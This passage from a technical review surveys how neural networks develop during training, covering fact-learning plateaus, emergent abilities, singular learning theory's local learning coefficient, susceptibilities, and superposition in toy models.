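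This is stronger evidence than an ablation in a finished model, because the penalty stops the structure from forming. But the penalty also discourages heads from attending to words that are informative for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues accept that they may have suppressed something closely associated with syntactic attention. A comparison of 25 BERT models that differ only in their seeds also complicates the finding, because the models with more syntactic attention had neither a lower loss nor better grammar. The two results could both be true if a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention to learn grammar, but more than that doesn't improve its grammar.

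### Facts and the plateau before them

Grammatical relations occur in every sentence, while most individual facts are rare. For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A biography gives the attributes in random order, using one of 25 sentence templates for each. For each person, the model saw only 20 of the templates in training. The researchers used the other five to test whether the model had learned the fact or had only memorized the training sentences.

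The name always comes before the attribute, so the loss on the attribute measures how well the model has learned that fact about the person. A model that has learned nothing about individuals does best by spreading its probability evenly over all possible values. For the degree subject, which has 100 possible values, this gives a loss of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned which values were possible, which brought it to this no-knowledge level. It then stayed there for a time nearly proportional to the number of people. Finally, it began to learn which attributes belonged to whom.

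Zucchet and colleagues had a good idea from earlier work of the circuit that recalls such facts. Early attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token. MLPs at that position then look up stored information about the person, and late attention moves the relevant item to where the model has to output it. They suspected that the plateau lasts until the attention part of this circuit works. Until late attention reaches the name, errors in predicting the attribute give the MLPs at the name's position little training signal.

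To test this, the researchers trained a reference model and saved copies at several points during training. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but forced it to use the attention patterns of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau let the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because attention at that stage went more to the words that show what kind of attribute comes next and less to the name.

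The experiment is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck, but it replaces all the attention patterns at once, so it can't isolate the late step of the circuit. Attention to names rose during the plateau, which suggests that the late step is responsible, but this evidence is only correlational. Models with a recurrent mechanism in place of attention went through the same three phases, so the bottleneck is probably not specific to transformers. As a side effect of learning facts about people in its training data, the model immediately started giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

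Learning a single fact may be much more gradual once a recall circuit exists. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that each time a large language model is trained on a new fact, the probability it assigns to that fact rises a little and then slowly falls.

### What exactly jumps

People who say that models learn in jumps can mean at least three things. The model's *behaviour* may jump, meaning that its score on a task rises abruptly. The *mechanism* may jump, meaning that a circuit's contribution rises abruptly from almost nothing to its full size. Or individual *components*, such as heads and neurons, may change abruptly. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

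In the transformer that grokked modular addition, behaviour jumped, but the circuit behind it had been growing for thousands of epochs. In the earlier calculation with a three-part circuit, the mechanism's output jumps even though its parts grow smoothly. The heads in BERT are closer to a case where the components themselves jump. Their spike remained when Chen and colleagues measured the amount of attention on the right word, which can vary continuously, instead of the share of correct guesses. But the softmax could still have turned a steady change in a head's weights into a rapid change in where it attends.

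### Jumps that come from the score

The best-known dispute is about jumps in behaviour, mostly across model sizes rather than over training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Their main example, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses, is arithmetic in the GPT-3 family. Accuracy, which requires the whole answer to be right, rose sharply with model size, but a score based on how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer improved smoothly.

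For example, if a model gets each of ten digits right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, accuracy on the whole number rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related effect in benchmarks that record only whether an underlying score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A steady rise in $Z$ then looks like a jump when it crosses $\tau$.

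If scoring explained everything, the jumps would disappear under continuous scores, but several do not:

- On three text-generation tasks in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scores that give partial credit still jumped.
- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) follows training checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the right choice, like accuracy, started to improve only when the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.
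- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ in their seeds, using each model's highest loss on any token of the answer. The models still fell into two clusters, one good and one bad.
- The break in BERT's grammar scores remained when Chen and colleagues used the relative probability of the two sentences.

However, a continuous measure isn't necessarily neutral. Probability is a nonlinear function of a model's output scores, so it can rise abruptly while those scores change steadily, as in the earlier calculation about leftover memorisation. The MMLU result shows a threshold, which is different from a jump because a score can stay flat up to some point and then rise gradually. These replies are enough to reject the view that all-or-nothing marking explains every jump, but they provide much less evidence about whether anything inside the models changed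 abruptly.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve may also be the sum of many small jumps, as Kunin and colleagues suggested. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which it has either learned or not. It also assumes that the $k$th most useful one helps predict a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to this share, the model learns the most widely used skills first.

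Suppose that $\alpha = 1$, that the most useful skill matters for 36% of tokens, and that the model learns it at step 1,000. Suppose also that learning a skill lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens for which it matters.

| Skill | Share of tokens | Learned at step | Drop in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| Second | 9% | 4,000 | 0.18 |
| Third | 4% | 9,000 | 0.08 |

Each skill arrives all at once for the tokens that need it, but the drops in average loss soon become tiny. The tenth skill arrives at step 100,000 and lowers the average loss by 0.007, too little to notice on a loss curve. With many skills, the loss still to be removed after $n$ of them is roughly $0.72/n$. Since $n$ grows as the square root of the number of steps $S$, this remaining loss falls as $S^{-1/2}$, a smooth power law. For other values of $\alpha$, the exponent is $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

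Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in a real network by training one on 500 separate parity problems with power-law frequencies. The loss on each problem stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were less clear for language models. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret this to mean that most tokens depend on several skills.

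This interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be a sum of jumps that nobody has separated yet. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also note that the abrupt improvements on single tokens could be noise, since they had only one seed for each model size.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the jumps. Their method, POLCA, divides up the loss by example and also by direction in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints, the weights move by some amount $\Delta w$. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$ of length 1, POLCA attributes to movement along $b$ a change in loss of about

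$$\langle b, \nabla L(x) \rangle \, \langle b, \Delta w \rangle$$

This is the slope of that example's loss along $b$, multiplied by the distance the weights moved along $b$. (The full formula also corrects for curvature.) Summing these changes over training gives one curve for each example and direction. The researchers choose the directions in which the loss surface has the highest curvature, then group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

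They first tried this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, where some digits of the answer require a carry. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position in the answer, but not by whether they required a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of digits involved one, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, many groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The curves for some of these groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

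So even one token's smooth loss curve can combine several separate events. It is less certain how abrupt these events are. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, even a gentle one. A sudden improvement along one direction may also coincide with a decline along another, in which case the model's performance on that example doesn't jump. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so they have applied it only to small models.

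### How the data shift the order and timing

Liu and colleagues compared two models trained on different data and found that they learned their tasks in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code. One might expect a larger difference if models learn the most widely used skills first, because changing the training data should then change the order.

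Timing seems easier to shift. In the biography experiments, the plateau became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, presumably because the model could build its recall circuit on the common people and then use it for everyone. The plateau was shortest when the frequency of the $i$th most common person was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. But the model then learns slowly about the rare people. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by training on a subset of the people first and on all of them equally afterwards.

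Early training on data other than natural language can also help. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, training it to produce the next step of a derivation. They then replaced the weights tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 of the tasks that Liu and colleagues had designed, it reached a mean accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model that started from random weights. It finished at 87.4%, against 77.3% for the other model. Starting with nested brackets helped less (80.3%), and starting with procedures such as sorting did not help (76.8%).

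More general measures hardly changed. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, ended at 11.07 with logic and 11.18 without. All the models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then levelled off, while their scores on the 17 tasks kept rising, so they again learned much of grammar before these other skills. The choice of tasks may explain part of the advantage, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with symbolic training reached 80%, which excludes any task that only the ordinary model learned.

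One plausible explanation for the faster learning is that the derivations build attention circuits that are also useful for text. The training data included copies of each derivation with randomly renamed symbols, so the model had to find symbols in the context rather than rely on memorising them. New language models similarly learned faster when given transplanted previous-token heads. But Cheng and colleagues analysed the overall geometry of the model's activations and weights, which doesn't identify particular circuits, so this explanation is still a guess.

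## Measuring stages of development from the geometry of the loss

Progress measures like those for modular addition require researchers to understand the finished circuit first. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* suggests measuring how much room the weights have to move before the loss rises, which doesn't require understanding the circuit. This room changes during training, and a change may indicate that something has formed in the network, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

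### How much room a solution has

If a model fits a straight line to data, every choice of slope and intercept gives a different line. Statisticians call such models *regular*. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) roughly defines a *singular* model as one in which different weights can give the same function, and practically all neural networks are singular. In a deep linear network with two weights in a chain, for example, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. The best solutions therefore form curves or surfaces, and some of these solutions have many more nearby weights with almost the same loss than others do.

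The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures this room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a quantity that Watanabe had defined for a whole model. Start from weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

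where $c$ is a constant and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (In some cases there is also a factor that grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.)

If a model has a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss is at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This range has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With loss $w^4$, the range has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2.

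A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, and $d$ weights that each have their own $w^2$ term give $\lambda = d/2$. The two-weight chain has $\lambda = 1/2$ if its target isn't zero, because only the product of the weights affects the loss. The LLC therefore counts the directions that the data constrain, with flatter directions counting for less.

A solution with a lower LLC is also simpler, in the sense that its weights take less information to specify. According to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), specifying a good enough weight setting takes about $\lambda$ more bits each time $\epsilon$ halves. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) supports this interpretation with its finding that LLC estimates for the Pythia models correlate closely with how far the models can be compressed without losing much accuracy.

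### A switch between two solutions

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian inference, which doesn't settle on one set of weights. It gives every possible setting a probability, the *posterior*, which depends on how well that setting fits $n$ training examples. The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and $L$ is the solution's average loss. The region with the lowest $F$ wins. The first term grows faster than the second, so a roomy solution can win when there are few examples and a more accurate one when there are many.

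Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but an LLC that is higher by 5. B gains $0.01n$ from its lower loss and gives up $5 \ln n$ for its higher complexity:

| Examples $n$ | B's gain from loss | B's cost from complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | A, by tens of billions to 1 |
| 3,500 | 35 | 40.8 | A, about 330 to 1 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | A, about 4 to 1 |
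| 4,400 | 44 | 41.9 | B, about 8 to 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | B, about 1,700 to 1 |

The preference switches at about $n = 4{,}200$, and most of the change happens within a few hundred examples, although neither solution has changed. These odds ignore smaller terms in $F$, which would move the switching point. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is preferred at any $n$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this comparison to the memorised and general solutions in grokking.

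One objection to this account is that gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. It follows a single path through the weights and can stay near a solution after the posterior has shifted to another, and $n$ is the number of examples, not training steps. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two processes a hypothesis rather than a theorem. In the best direct comparison, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that both processes made rapid transitions in small autoencoders, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* reports that the sudden drops in loss during saddle-to-saddle dynamics in deep linear networks coincide with rises in the learning coefficient. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link to stages in ordinary training as conjectural. The LLC could be a useful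 measurement even if the Bayesian account of why stages occur is wrong, because the geometry around a solution is a property of the loss and not of the training method.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around their trained values and record how much the loss rises. At each step, the sampling program moves the weights slightly downhill, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards the starting point. The estimate is

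$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during the walk} - L(w^*)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. In a narrow valley the noise raises the loss more than it does in a wide one.

The one-weight examples show why this gives the right exponent. Without the pull, a perfect sampler would visit each $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$. If the loss is $w^2$, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4.

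In real networks, the result depends on the sampler's settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the pull must be weak enough for the walk to cover the whole valley, but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring ones. Researchers often choose settings by trial and error. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, used a grid of values to look for a range where the estimate no longer depended on the step size. The method also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training.

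Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that existing convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC is known, with up to about 100 million weights. The samplers recovered real information about the geometry, and the most accurate one rescales the step for each weight. But a transformer's true LLC is unknown, so nobody can check the estimates there in the same way.

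### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, without MLPs. They smoothed its LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage:

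| Stage | Training steps | Changes they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached the statistics of two-token sequences |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model began to use position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |

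In LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to use the same parts of the residual stream, before their roles were visible in their attention patterns.

The other model had about 50,000 parameters. Like the attention model that Kunin and colleagues studied, it had to infer a new linear rule from the example pairs in each prompt. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to answer zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

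The boundaries come from the LLC alone, and runs with other seeds had similar boundaries. In the regression model, measures based only on the curvature of the loss did not show them clearly. However, the title says that degeneracy (the technical term for this kind of room) "drives" development, while the experiments show only that the two change at around the same times. Researchers can usually find some change during a long stage of training, so a match between a stage and a change is only modest evidence. The method also identifies a stage only once the LLC has levelled off again, so it can't by itself forecast the next stage, which a safety application might require.

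The LLC fell in LM3 and during the regression model's third and fourth stages, which the theory doesn't fully explain. The standard examples of a switch, like the one with solutions A and B, involve a rise instead. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower $F$, and simplification occurs in other cases, such as the cleanup phase of grokking. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation step went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall, but they have no similar explanation for the language model.

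### The complexity of a single attention head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured individual parts of the same language model. They computed the *refined LLC* of a head by letting only that head's weights vary. The refined LLC curves for the 16 heads started out similar and then diverged during training. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had determined separately.

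Many of these heads mainly help predict *multigrams*, common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have higher refined LLCs, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower ones. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information a component stores.

A second refinement changes the data used to measure the loss. The model's two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher value than the other on program code. This suggested that the head with the higher value had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. Ablation supported this interpretation, since removing that head harmed the model's predictions most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

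The two refinements together also revealed a circuit that nobody had described before. A one-layer transformer can learn only simple multigrams, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the output of such a model as their data. From LM3 onwards, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads fell on this data, although ablations showed that the heads were still involved in predicting multigrams. One explanation was that the heads were losing simple multigrams and starting to supply information to multigram heads in the second layer.

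To test this, the researchers studied a second-layer head that closes brackets. They replaced only the input it received from the first-layer multigram heads. For nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the time they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. They call this group of cooperating heads the *multigram circuit*. This result is a better argument for the method than the stage boundaries are, because the LLC estimates led the researchers to a specific mechanism that patching then supported. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of their LLC estimates more than the values.

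### When a training example matters most

The same sampling method can estimate how training on one example affects the model's prediction for another. If nearby weight settings that improve the prediction for one example also tend to improve it for a second, training on the first should help the second. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measure this *influence* as the covariance between the two losses with its sign reversed, and track it through training.

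The theory predicts that influence can peak during a switch between solutions. Suppose the posterior has moved a share $p$ of its probability from an old solution to a new one, and the new one changes the losses on two examples by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The covariance then includes an extra term

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

If the new solution lowers both losses by 2, this term is 0.04 when $p$ is 1%, rises to 1 when $p$ is 50%, and falls back to 0.04 when $p$ is 99%. It is largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions. If the new solution lowers one example's loss and raises the other's, the term is negative, so influence can change sign.

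Lee and colleagues first tested this on a deep linear network learning the properties of animals and plants. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals, but hurt later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. They also removed examples for only short periods, and this did the most damage at the peak of the estimated influence.

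In Pythia models, the influence between tokens in repeated phrases began to grow at around step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then weakened. Lee and colleagues note that this matches earlier measurements of the induction circuit's strength. But the influence peaked long after the circuit started to form, which doesn't look much like a brief switch between two solutions. Their intervention on a small language model is stronger evidence that timing matters. Giving repeated phrases more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

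### Susceptibilities

A *susceptibility* measures how a component of the network responds to a slight shift in the training data towards some pattern, perhaps program code or one particular token in context. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the term from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to, for example, a magnetic field. For an attention head, the response is the change in how much the loss rises, on average, when that head's weights vary. The susceptibility equals a covariance that researchers can estimate by sampling with the original data, so they don't have to retrain the model.

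A negative susceptibility means changes to the head that make the model worse overall also tend to make this token less likely, so the head supports the prediction. A positive susceptibility means the head works against it. Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for many tokens and all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model. One pattern, in which the heads respond together, accounted for about 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The remaining variation was enough to separate the induction heads from the multigram heads.

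*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed these responses over training. It maps tokens so that two are close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways. At step 900, different kinds of tokens were still mostly mixed. Tokens in repeated phrases then moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. A group of spaces and line breaks also split off, which the researchers interpret as a new structure for counting spaces. Maps from four seeds looked very similar. Reducing 16 dimensions to two can distort distances, but averages calculated without the map showed the same main changes.

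At a somewhat larger scale, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable groups of tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. About half matched features from sparse autoencoders, an overlap that would be unlikely if two such different methods were both detecting only their own artefacts. The groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) criticises the approach because susceptibilities describe a sampled posterior around the current weights, not what the network does when training continues. Unless researchers actually continue training several times from the same checkpoint, they can't tell whether a response is reproducible.

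### Choosing data to change what forms

Wang and Murfet address part of this criticism by using susceptibilities to choose training data and then training real networks. In the 3-million-parameter model, they gave the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, and trained four models with each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner. Models with the normal weight of 1 typically had one induction head, and those with a weight of 4 often had three. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can be used to identify the right tokens, but it does little to test the Bayesian theory. Experiments with small Pythia models had already shown that removing or duplicating repetitive text has similar effects.

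In a second experiment, which depends more on the theory, small transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data contained no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". Checking the nesting and merely counting the brackets therefore both fitted the data perfectly. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

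Since both rules have zero training loss, the theory favours whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other, added similar ones to the data, and trained 100 models on each version:

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31% |
| More strings that are almost nested | Make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
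| More strings with almost equal counts | Make counting more complex | 50% |

Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, even though the two rules give the same answers on all the added examples. But the strings with almost equal counts, which were predicted to raise the LLC of counting, lowered the LLC of both rules, and lowered that of nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that they had changed the data too much for a theory about very small changes. The experiment therefore supports the idea that gradient descent is more likely to reach a solution when its LLC is lower relative to that of the alternative, but shows that susceptibilities don't reliably predict how the LLC will change.

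### A test in a billion-parameter model

Most of these experiments use very small models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the approach at every checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first used ablation, patching and similar methods to identify a circuit that completes strings of nested brackets. The circuit involves 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. They then compared these results with the geometry of the loss around each component.

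With standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the region around the trained solution. Pulling the weights back toward that solution strongly enough to prevent this made the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss. Ji and colleagues therefore made small random changes to the weights and kept only those that preserved the predictions.

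Within this region, the loss was almost exactly a parabola. The estimated LLC was essentially a count of sufficiently curved directions, and corrections for anything other than curvature typically changed it by about 0.03%. At the scale where the model's predictions stay the same, the distinction between $w^2$ and $w^4$ therefore hardly affected the result, and ordinary measures of curvature would have worked nearly as well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that curvature missed the stages of the regression model, because the standard sampler used there may pick up changes in the loss further from the trained weights.

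At the final checkpoint, ranking components by an LLC estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by ablation effect (rank correlation 0.64). Over training, a component's total curvature also tended to rise with its ablation effect (median correlation 0.51), but most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The number of curved directions tracked ablation effects moderately well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't add to the number of curved directions.

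On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The LLC may therefore be better for detecting that a model is reorganising than for identifying which components of a large model matter for a particular task.

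## Why one neuron comes to respond to several things

In the networks that learned modular addition, most neurons ended up with a single frequency. Many neurons in larger networks are harder to describe. For example, one polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can often lower its loss by representing more features than it has neurons, and features that rarely occur together can share neurons without raising the loss much. The features in one neuron may therefore be unrelated. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata offered a different explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls *recursive generalization*. He proposes that a neuron first learns one thing and then extends its response step by step to related things, until the first and the last no longer look alike. Both explanations describe how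 a neuron forms, but most of the evidence comes from networks that have finished training.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise through ordinary training. Their toy model takes a list $x$ of $n$ features, compresses it to a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to reconstruct the original:

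$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Each feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance $I$.

With two features and one dimension, $W$ consists of two weights, and there are three natural solutions:

- $W = [1, 0]$ keeps the first feature and drops the second.
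- $W = [0, 1]$ keeps the second and drops the first.
- $W = [1, -1]$ stores both, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one.

Suppose the weights are $[1, -1]$, the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent. Then $h$ is 0.8, and multiplying by the weights again gives 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. It is also perfect when only the second feature is present. But if the features are 0.8 and 0.6, they partly cancel, so $h$ is 0.2 and the reconstruction is 0.2 and 0. Both values are too low by 0.6.

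Sharing therefore costs something only when both features are present. If each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, this happens with probability $p^2$. The average squared error on each feature is then 1/6 (with $b$ at zero), so the expected loss is $p^2(I_1+I_2)/6$. If the model drops the second feature, it can do no better than always output that feature's average, which costs $I_2(p/3 - p^2/4)$. With $I_1 = 1$, the losses are:

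| Probability that a feature is present | Drop the second ($I_2 = 1$) | Share ($I_2 = 1$) | Drop the second ($I_2 = 0.1$) | Share ($I_2 = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.0083 | 0.1833 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.0104 | 0.0458 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00002 |

Two equally important features should share the dimension when each is present less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, they should share it when each is present less than 16% of the time, and above that the model should drop the second. If the second is ten times as important as the first and both are common, the model should use the dimension for the second alone. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained followed this pattern, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Without the ReLU, the −0.8 in the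 example would remain as an error, and sharing would never be worthwhile.

These figures compare finished solutions, which gradient descent still has to find. Suppose that only one feature is ever present at a time, and keep $b$ at zero. If the two weights start with opposite signs, they don't affect each other, and the square of each grows along the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network. If they start with the same sign, each feature also produces a false signal for the other, and the loss is proportional to

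$$1 + (1 - w_1^2 - w_2^2)^2$$

Training then stops when $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$, with a loss as high as if the model had dropped one feature. With random starting signs, this would happen half the time. The full model has other ways to reach a better solution, since its biases can change and both features are sometimes present. But the calculation may help explain why Elhage and colleagues found their smallest models hard to optimise and had to train many copies to find good solutions.

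### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Five equally rare features in two dimensions form a pentagon. Each gives its two neighbours a false signal of about 0.31, which a negative bias removes, and gives the other two a negative signal, which the ReLU removes. Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that feature $i$ gets as

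$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_k (u_i \cdot W_k)^2}$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, gives the feature's direction, and $u_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The share is 1/2 for a feature in an opposite pair and 2/5 for one in an ideal pentagon. In a model with many features, some features jumped from one share to another during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Here too, a loss curve might hide many small jumps.

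Rotating the hidden layer of this model leaves the output unchanged, so nothing ties a feature to a particular neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were common, but neurons became polysemantic as the features became rarer. Each network they showed was the best of 1,000 runs, so the results are better evidence about which solutions are optimal than about what one training run usually produces. They also trained networks to output the absolute value of every feature, and these networks could do so even when features shared neurons.

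Even in the toy model, which features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. Features that never occur together are the most likely to share one, pointing in opposite directions along it, while features that occur together tend to get separate dimensions. If the model lacks room to separate two features that occur together, it merges them into one coarser feature.

The amount of training data also affects what a model represents in superposition. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the first toy model on limited datasets, with two hidden dimensions and 10,000 features, each present in one example in a thousand. With little data, the model memorised whole training examples in superposition, giving each its own direction. With enough data, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored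 the rest. Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment and found that models began to learn general features when each feature occurred roughly ten times in the dataset, whatever its sparsity. These experiments compared datasets of different sizes, so they don't show whether a model shifts from memorising examples to representing features within a single training run.

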